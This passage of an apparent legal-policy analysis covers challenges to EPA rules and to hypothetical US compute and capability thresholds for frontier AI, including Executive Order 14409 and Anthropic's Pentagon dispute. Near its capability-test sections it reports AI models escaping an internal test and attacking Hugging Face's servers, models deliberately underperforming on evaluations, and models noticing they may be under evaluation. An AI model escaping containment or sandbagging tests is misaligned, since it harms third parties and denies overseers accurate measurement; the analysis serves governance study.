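In *Kentucky*, the judges refused the EPA's request and decided the case themselves. They read the statute as requiring a thorough review only every five years, so that the agency could respond quickly to new science in between. On costs, they pointed out that the EPA had not discussed the precedents against it. Under *Loper Bright*, the EPA's new reading of the statute got no more deference than its old one would have. The EPA's change of position also could not alter the evidence or the reasons it had published in 2024.

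Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as part of a pattern of the administration asking courts to cancel rules to avoid notice and comment. If the court had granted it, the limit would have gone back to 12 without the EPA having to publish a proposal, answer critics or explain why it no longer believed its own scientists. An agency that sincerely thinks a rule is illegal should be able to tell the court so, but that is only a reason for judges to consider its argument, as they did here.

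On August 28, 2026, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government filed a brief supporting them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that over 84% of particle emissions come from sources such as wildfires and road dust, which states can hardly control. The Chamber's case page still listed the petition as pending in late November. The 9 µg/m³ limit remains in force for now. If the Supreme Court required a thorough review, the limit could be overturned even though no court had found fault with the science behind it.

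The EPA has treated the PFAS limits differently. It still defends the 4 ppt limits for PFOA and PFOS against water suppliers and industry, but it wants to drop the four other limits in the 2024 rule. Three of those cap individual chemicals at 10 ppt. The fourth covers mixtures: a supplier divides the amount of each chemical by a reference level, adds up the results, and exceeds the limit if the total is more than 1. For example, water with 6 ppt of PFHxS and 5 ppt of PFNA meets both individual limits but scores

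6/10 + 5/10 = 1.1

In September 2025 the EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel these four limits because the agency had not followed the statute's procedure for public comment. The court refused in January 2026, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. In March it refused to put that part of the case on hold. In May the EPA proposed to repeal the four limits through notice and comment. It also proposed to give suppliers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. The court heard arguments on the whole rule on September 18, the latest step in Harvard's tracker.

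Whether a court or the EPA removes a limit matters more for drinking water than for soot. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, when the EPA revises a limit, the new version must protect health at least as well as the old one. If a court cancelled the four limits as unlawful, the EPA would avoid a dispute over that provision. If the EPA repeals them itself, opponents can argue that it has weakened protection, which Congress prohibited. The EPA would probably answer that the provision cannot preserve limits that were never lawfully adopted, and the dispute would return to whether the agency followed the right procedure in 2024.

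## Testing a US compute threshold for AI models

Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to "define 'frontier model' to cover general-purpose AI models with the potential to cause severe harm". After notice and comment, the department defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of such models must report their training runs and safety tests to the department. A company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP sues under the APA.

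The company can challenge the department's authority, its use of compute as the measure, the value of 10^26, its treatment of alternatives and its plan for updating the number. The department would probably win on authority. It would be most vulnerable on the value, because the original reason for choosing 10^26 went out of date in early 2025.

### What the threshold counts

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate its training compute:

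training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

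6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public list of large models, gives the same figure, which is 38% of the 10^26 threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of this size.

The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, performing 10^26 operations would take about 41,000 chips 13 weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

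Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out. It gave numerical estimates above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26). The list seems to stop in mid-2025, so these counts are minimums. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10^26 in later years, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the number above 10^25.

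| Threshold | Known models, about mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 with numerical estimates | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 in other scenarios), and over 200 by 2030 |

Many developers do not publish enough information for either method, so Epoch AI often works backwards from a model's test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a model that Epoch AI puts at 7 × 10^25 could therefore easily be above the threshold.

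### Authority

The company would first argue that the department defined the term by the amount of computation, when Congress was concerned with harm. But Congress expressly told the department to define the term, and *Legal Considerations* expects agencies to keep that kind of power after *Loper Bright*.

The benzene case gives the company a better argument. OSHA lost because it had not found a significant risk before it acted, and the company could say that the department has found only that some models are large. The answer depends on the word "potential". The department would not have to prove that a model will probably cause harm, but it would need some evidence that models of this kind could. It might start with the three dangers in Executive Order 14110: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. It would then need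 test results showing that some models trained with more than 10^26 operations come close to being able to do at least one of these.

The major questions doctrine would probably not help the company. Even if 30 developers each spent $1 million on reports, the total would be $30 million, far below the $472 million that the court in the overtime-pay case considered too small to trigger the doctrine.

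### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The department's best argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler add that the estimate costs little, and that cloud companies could help check it without seeing trade secrets. Evading the threshold by cutting compute also usually produces a weaker model. And since large training runs are expensive, the threshold covers few firms and leaves out universities and start-ups. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) similarly judged compute the best measure available before a model's release.

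The argument also needs a link between compute and danger. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Its abilities also improve, but less predictably, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A more able model can do more damage if misused, so the department can plausibly argue that more compute means more potential for harm.

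Two of the practical advantages are weaker than they look. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own compute figures, without an independent technical check. The threshold also will not spare small firms forever. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If that continues, a run that costs $100 million today will cost about $30 million in three years.

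The company's best evidence against a compute threshold is GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. New techniques for teaching models to reason let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI also says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

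This is a particular problem for a threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25, with low precision, so both OpenAI models would have fallen below the threshold, while Grok-3 would have been covered. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute (about 6.3 × 10^25). The company could argue that the rule would have missed most of the leading models of 2023 to 2025. The department could reply that Epoch AI expected the growth in compute to resume with GPT-6, but it would need OpenAI's own figures to prove this.

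Developers can also get more out of a given amount of training compute in other ways:

- In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. DistilBERT is small and old, so the saving may not be typical of frontier models.
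- Fine-tuning and similar improvements can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. A model trained on 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one trained on up to 2 × 10^26.
- A developer can let a finished model think for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that this could let a model trained on 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. The extra work happens after training, so the threshold does not count it.

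The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the general objection in 2024. In Ansari's summary of her paper, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks what a threshold is for. They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and only then decide on safety measures. Ansari agrees with Hooker that compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but still considers it useful as a first filter. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that treats every model above 10^26 as dangerous than against one that requires its developer to file a report.

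The company would also argue that nobody knows exactly what to count. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses that model to write training data for a smaller one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the larger model's training counts towards the smaller model's total, that total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller model is covered. Otherwise, neither model is covered.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute used and rarely more than 14%. That was sensible in 2024, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers have since been increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Erben and colleagues would instead count all computation that directly contributes to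 the deployed model's parameters, with listed exclusions. The department could reasonably choose either approach, but relying on the 1% figure without checking it would repeat the FCC's mistake of using old data about a market that had changed.

On this evidence, a court would probably uphold compute as the measure for a reporting duty. The overtime-pay ruling rejects a proxy that "frequently yields different results" from the characteristic Congress chose, and the company can show many mismatches between compute and capability. But the statute refers to the potential for harm, which is broader than being the best model on the market. A model can trail its rivals at coding and still help someone attack a power grid. The company's objection that the rule misses some models is weaker, because courts often let agencies deal with part of a problem first.

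Epoch AI inferred some models' compute from their test scores. The department cannot use those estimates to show that compute predicts test scores, because Epoch AI assumed that relationship when making them. It needs compute figures that come from developers or their hardware.

### Why 10^26

*Legal Considerations* explains that the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less when Biden signed his order in 2023 and California drafted SB 1047. A model above the 10^26 threshold would therefore be a significant step into unknown territory, and the government wanted to know about it. That was a good reason at the time, but since xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a new model above the threshold is not necessarily such a step.

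If the department simply copied the figure from the order, the company would have a strong argument against it. In *Leather Industries*, the EPA lost because its limits were based on the sludge that plants already produced rather than on the danger of the metals in it. The 10^26 figure similarly reflects how much compute companies had used by 2023. The department would need up-to-date evidence connecting the number to severe harm.

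In a hypothetical example, the department tests 40 models for their ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. Two of the 20 models trained on between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP succeed, as do 14 of the 20 trained on more than 10^26. The department could then justify a threshold of 10^26 by explaining that a threshold of 10^25 would double the number of reports to find two more dangerous models, while a much higher one would miss many of the 14. Under the line-drawing doctrine, the department would not have to explain why it chose 10^26 over 1.1 × 10^26.

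If the results were 12 out of 20 and 14 out of 20, the danger would hardly change at 10^26. The department might then defend the threshold by citing its workload. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a small office may be unable to read more reports than that. A court might accept this reason for a first reporting rule if the department admitted that smaller models could be dangerous too. But the reason would be open to challenge, because ranking models by size does not estimate the harm they could cause.

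The department could also say it was being cautious, because abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. The word "potential" gives it more room for caution than "likely" gave the Fisheries Service in the lobster case. But sudden jumps are a reason to choose a low number, and don't explain why that number should be 10^26.

The department would most probably lose on the threshold's numeric value. The likely remedy is remand without vacatur, because the department might be able to supply better reasons and requiring the reports in the meantime would do little harm.

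### The alternatives

A court would expect the department to discuss the obvious alternatives, particularly those commenters had raised. The department could answer several of them briefly. The final version of SB 1047 also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train, which protects small firms but is unrelated to harm. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The department could answer that such models are not general-purpose, so the statute does not cover them. Heim and Koessler say that "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, would be a better proxy but is much harder to measure. Capability tests come closer to what Congress asked about, but developers cannot run them until a model exists.

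A relative definition deserves a longer answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, so a model one year behind would have about a fifth of the largest model's compute. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would then be

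5 × 10^26 ÷ 5 = 10^26 FLOP

This would justify 10^26 well under a statute about the most advanced models. It would be seriously flawed under a statute about severe harm, because a dangerous model would leave the category as soon as its rivals moved a year ahead, even though it had not become any safer. Developers would also have trouble predicting whether they were covered, because coverage would depend on training runs that their competitors keep secret. The department could fix that problem by publishing a figure each year, but dangerous models would still leave the category as their rivals advanced.

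The company's strongest alternative is to treat the threshold as a presumption, which a developer could rebut by showing that its model lacked the potential for severe harm. The department could easily offer this, and it would address the complaint that a big model may be harmless. If a commenter proposed it and the department said nothing, the omission would look like the one in *State Farm*, where the agency never discussed requiring airbags. For a reporting duty, though, the department could reasonably reply that a developer would have to rebut the presumption by submitting its compute and test results, which the rule already requires.

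### How fast the number drifts

The threshold stands for the capability that 10^26 FLOP buys when the department adopts it. Better algorithms and data then reduce the compute that the same capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is

10^26 ÷ r^t

Nobody knows *r* with much confidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

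| Yearly reduction | Compute for the same capability after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 2.7 times (halving every 8.4 months) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If Ho's best guess is right, a developer two years later could match the weakest model covered by the original rule with 1% of the compute, and would not have to report the new model.

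MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. Ho distrusts this method because each line rests on only a few models, and he notes that it has occasionally produced absurd figures, such as 30,000 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimated how much capability improves each year at a fixed level of compute. Its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale.

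The rate may also vary with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large models far more than small ones. If so, a small developer may catch up more slowly than the table suggests. But Ho points out that the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and that it extrapolated from there to 10^23. The hypothetical threshold is a thousand times higher than that.

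The company would argue that the threshold will soon fail to identify the models Congress cared about, and that the department failed to consider this problem. The department could answer that the number was right when it was adopted and that it will review the number regularly. That answer would probably be enough in the first lawsuit if the department discussed the problem in the final rule and gave a date for the review. If the department ignored the problem, the company would have a good claim, because almost every serious paper on compute thresholds mentions it.

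Whether a later change should raise or lower the threshold is harder to settle. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold must fall as dangerous models take less compute to train, and that compute rules may become unworkable if a single consumer chip can ever train one. Ansari's paper on hardware reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The two recommendations serve different purposes. A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering every model with a given capability, but raise it to cover only the leading models, whose training runs will be 25 times larger in two years if they keep growing fivefold a year.

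Because the hypothetical statute is about harm, drift is a reason to lower the threshold. Two of Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising a threshold would still fit such a statute: experience may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or society may become better at defending itself. Either would be a good explanation for a higher number, but the growth of the largest models would not. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that a clear statement of the policy's goal should guide the choice of threshold.

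Even a willing agency may be too slow. *Legal Considerations* says that notice and comment can take from several months to several years. During an 18-month rulemaking, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 4 at the 2.7 rate, or 32 at Ho's best guess. The department can skip notice and comment for "good cause", but it would have trouble claiming an emergency it had foreseen for years. The US government had this problem in the 1990s with its export controls on supercomputers. The controls used a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second, which ordinary computers kept exceeding. Officials raised the threshold repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless.

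An automatic formula would avoid the delay, but it would build in a rate that nobody can estimate well. After two years, the low and high ends of Ho's range would give thresholds that differ by a factor of 625. A better rule would require a review whenever a model below the threshold did as well as models above it on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the department ignored such a result, the company's opponents could petition for a lower threshold and cite the show-horse case.

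### Reporting or blocking release

Suppose the department goes further and forbids developers to release any model above 10^26 without its approval. This rule would be much harder to defend, even though the number, the measure and the evidence are the same.

| | Duty to report | Ban on release without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of covering a harmless model | Paperwork | Lost sales while the developer waits |
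| Evidence available when the duty applies | Estimated compute, if the report is due before training | Compute and tests of the finished model |
| Fit with Heim and Koessler's advice | Close | Only as a precaution that the department can lift |
| Likely result | Upheld, if the department explains the value | Struck down or sent back, unless developers have a quick way to clear a model |

The second row matters most. Before training, the department can say it uses compute because nothing better exists. By the time a developer wants to release a model, the developer can test what the model does. If the department still relied on compute alone, it would ignore better evidence about the question Congress asked. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute if regulators can remove them when they prove unnecessary, but would generally not let compute alone decide which safety measures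 a developer must take in the end.

Mistakes also cost far more. Suppose the rule covers 30 models, of which 20 are harmless. If a report costs $500,000, the department wastes $10 million of the developers' money. If approval takes three months and each month of delay costs a developer $100 million, the waste is

20 × 3 × $100 million = $6 billion

The department would have to explain why the added safety was worth the cost, unless the statute barred it from considering cost. A court would also be more likely to ask whether Congress, which told the department only to define a term, had clearly authorized a licensing system. The company might also argue that a ban on releasing a model restricts speech in violation of the First Amendment.

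A ban could still be lawful if Congress clearly authorized it and the department used compute only as a filter to decide which models to test. Developers whose models passed could release them promptly, and the department could defend each refusal with evidence about the specific model.

### The record to compile

Before it publishes the final rule, the department should put the following in the record:

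- A description of the severe harms it wants to prevent, with test results showing that some existing models come close to causing them.
- A table of models with their compute and their results on those tests, including models well below 10^26. It should show how many dangerous models each possible threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would cover, at 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26.
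- A counting rule that covers fine-tuning, reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, with worked examples. Where possible, the department should estimate each model's compute from both its size and its hardware, and explain any large difference.
- A range of estimates for algorithmic progress, the drift that each implies, and a date or event that will trigger a review.
- A short answer to each alternative that commenters proposed, above all the presumption.
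- An estimate of the cost to developers and of the number of reports that its staff can read.

The table of models would be the hardest part, because developers treat much of this information as secret. The department should publish at least a summary that outsiders can criticize, or it will face the complaint that Judge Wilkey made about the studies of lead in petrol. It should also check companies' figures against an independent source. Ansari thinks cloud providers' billing records can already be used for this, although they do not cover companies that own their chips.

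If the department cannot get the data in advance, it has good reason to begin by requiring only reports. It could set a cautious reporting threshold, perhaps below 10^26, and say that it does not yet know where the danger starts. Justice Stevens similarly let OSHA require monitoring below its benzene limit. After two years of reports, the department would have developers' own compute figures and test results, and could use them to move the threshold or justify a stricter duty.

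## Testing a US capability threshold for AI models

Suppose the Commerce Department replaces its compute threshold with a capability threshold. Under the same statute, which covers models "with the potential to cause severe harm", it defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model that completes at least 50 of 100 tasks in a hacking test. This threshold fits the statute better because hacking is a way to cause severe harm, while compute only tends to accompany hacking skills. But it is harder to defend as a measurement, because a developer can add up the compute it used, while a model's test score depends on how someone decides to run the test.

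In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set a capability threshold for AI models. The test is classified and the government has not published the number, so a company that wanted to challenge the threshold would first have to learn the number.

### What a test catches that compute misses

A developer can attack compute as a poor proxy, as employers attacked the minimum salary in the overtime-pay cases, but it would struggle to make that argument against a test of dangerous skills. If a company distils a large model into a small one that hacks just as well, both get the same score. Better algorithms don't weaken the threshold either, because a model that completes 50 tasks in 2028 will be as good at them as one that does so now, even if it took far less compute to train.

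The danger posed by a model with a given score can still change. If software companies fix the kinds of flaw that the test covers, a model that scores 50 may do much less damage than before. The department would then have a reason to raise the threshold or replace the tasks.

Developers cannot test a model before they train it, so a capability threshold suits duties that apply before release better than duties that apply before training. A hacking test does not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the department would need several tests to cover several dangers. It could give each test its own threshold or weigh the results together, as the EPA did with its nine factors in *Catawba County*.

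### One model, two scores

Imagine a model that always completes 30 of the 100 hacking tasks and never completes another 30. On each of the remaining 40, it has a 25% chance of success every time it tries. The department gives it one attempt per task, and on average it completes

30 + (40 × 0.25) = 40 tasks

An outside laboratory gives it five attempts per task and counts the task as complete if any of them works. The average is now

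30 + 40 × (1 − 0.75^5) ≈ 61 tasks

The model scores well below the threshold of 50 when it gets one attempt and well above it when it gets five. Both set-ups are reasonable. A criminal can often try as many times as he likes, which favours five attempts, but a failed attack may alert the target, which favours one. The word "potential" in the statute also favours five. Under the line-drawing doctrine, a court would probably accept either choice if the department stated it in the rule and gave a reason. If the rule left the number of attempts open, officials could choose it after seeing the results, and a developer whose model got five attempts would object if a rival's model got only one.

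The department would have to make similar choices about prompts, tools and how long the model may work on each task. The gains that Heim and Koessler cite from improvements made after training suggest how much these choices could matter. The number of copies matters too, because a test that runs one agent at a time could miss what many can do together. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit group filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules.

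Even if the department settles all of this, 100 tasks are only a sample of the hacking a model might do. A model that would complete 47% of all such tasks has about a 31% chance of completing 50 or more of 100 tasks chosen at random. The department would need about 2,400 tasks to estimate the true rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

### Leaked questions and suspicious models

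SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of programming ability in which models had to fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These two faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model can complete 40% of unfamiliar hacking tasks but has memorized the answers to 20 of the 100. It scores

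20 + (80 × 0.4) = 52

and crosses the threshold, although it would have scored 40 on fresh tasks. If the checks also reject a quarter of its correct answers, its score falls to 39. The errors nearly cancel here, but the department could not rely on that. The EPA made a similar argument about its forecasts of power plants' fuel use, and the D.C. Circuit rejected it.

A score can also be too low because the model holds back. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not what it can do, and a model that considers it might be in one may not act on that. The figure therefore doesn't show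 that the model hid any skill, but it makes it harder to assume that models behave the same way outside a test.

If crossing the threshold were expensive, a developer could train its model to underperform on the test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. The department could respond by retraining versions of the model to perform better and testing those, if the rule gave it enough access.

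None of these problems makes a capability threshold unlawful. The department could answer much of the criticism in the rule itself. It could specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, retest on fresh tasks any model that scored close to 50, and have outside experts audit the scoring while keeping the tasks secret.

It would also have to explain how 50 tasks relate to severe harm. Like the sludge percentile in *Leather Industries*, a round number of test questions does not measure risk. An event might be a better cutoff, such as a model carrying out a complete attack on a realistic copy of a company's network. The department would still have to specify the number of attempts, because a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will probably fail ten times in a row but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

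### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns ordinary cybersecurity. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of federal computer systems and to form a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws. He also told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack.

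Section 3 concerns new models. Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
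- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. In the text, the word seems to refer to setting the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as also covering whether a given model has crossed the threshold. The difference would matter in court, because a threshold affects every developer, while a decision about one model mainly affects the company that made it.

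The section does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, and the order gives nobody a right that a court can enforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and warns that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt some open models, which anyone can download. If so, coverage does not depend on capability alone, although an open model that hacks well is at least as easy to misuse as a closed one. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that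 the framework was still unpublished and that which models it covered was unclear.

### Whether anyone could sue over a designation

The NSA is an agency, so a developer could in principle sue its director under the APA, though not Trump. But a designation formally requires nothing of the developer, which may keep its model to itself and release it when it likes, so a court would probably find no final action and no injury. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by states over Trump's directives on mail-in ballots. According to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), six justices found that the disputed sections required nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch". Trump's instructions about the benchmark also require nothing of anyone outside it.

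The developer would have a better case if officials treated the designation as binding, for example by threatening to cancel its government contracts unless it delayed a release by 30 days. The clause about enforceable rights stops the developer from suing to enforce the order, but the developer could still bring this suit under the APA or the Constitution.

A business that the government excluded from the trusted partners might also sue. A cybersecurity company may lose customers, for example, if a rival gets a powerful model a month earlier. The company would have to show that the government, rather than the developer, had excluded it.

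### Reasons that only a judge can read

If a suit went ahead, the government could show its classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the developer. The D.C. Circuit has allowed this in cases about groups the State Department designated as foreign terrorist organizations. But it also held that such a group must get notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before the designation, unless the government shows that early notice would harm security or foreign policy. In 2026 the court applied the notice requirement to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

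In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never had to decide whether a designation could rest critically on evidence the group had not seen. An AI designation might rest almost entirely on such evidence, because the test and threshold are both classified. The developer would also have to show that the designation took away something the Constitution protects, which is doubtful while the scheme is voluntary.

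Secrecy also removes the criticism that normally improves an agency's reasoning. The APA exempts military functions from notice and comment, and the NSA would probably rely on that exemption. In the hacking example, a judge reading alone would see a score of 61 against a threshold of 50 and might not think to ask how many attempts the model had, a question the developer's engineers would raise immediately.

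There are good reasons to keep parts of the test secret. Hickok accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy should also keep the tasks out of training data. But OpenAI found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because it could inspect them. A classified test could reject correct answers for years without anyone outside the government noticing.

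The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the pass mark. It could also let experts with security clearances examine the secret material on a developer's behalf. Trump's order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which might allow a company to check its own score. The public would still have little to compare that score with. Hickok cites news that the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

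### The freedom-of-information suit

Protect Democracy requested records about the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It is seeking the framework's text, the terms for taking part in the clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for both schemes, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold. It also asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up disclosure, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

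By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported. On October 30 it told the group that it was withholding all 30 of the relevant records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

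| Record | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages, dated July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity statute and privileged deliberations |
| A draft executive order, seven pages, which the government cites on legal authority | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | National security, the same statute and commercial confidentiality |

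The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The messages could also help a company that the government left out, since they suggest that officials approve partners rather than leaving the choice to developers. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the withheld records by November 6.

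Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would not reveal the threshold. A judge in this kind of case decides whether the government may keep a document secret and does not consider whether a number is reasonable.

### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

Two courts reached opposite results in 2026 when they ruled on a security judgment about the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had let the military use its Claude models, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a supply chain risk. The department then applied that label under two statutes, and Anthropic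 challenged the two designations in separate courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27. Her grounds had little to do with how Claude works:

| Ground | What decided it |
|---|---|
| Retaliation, under the First Amendment | Officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government |
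| Due process | Anthropic got no notice or chance to respond, and the government showed no urgency |
| The statute's definition | It covers sabotage and similar subversion by an adversary, not open disagreement about contract terms |
| The statute's procedure | Hegseth never discussed less intrusive measures, and the wrong official assessed the risk |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | The reasons were implausible, changed during the case and appeared to be a pretext |

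The last ground comes closest to a technical question. The government first suggested that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. It later stopped relying on that risk and argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Lin did not have to decide how risky such models are. The government asked for the "most deferential" review of its predictions, a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*, but Lin answered that the label would fail "even according maximum deference".

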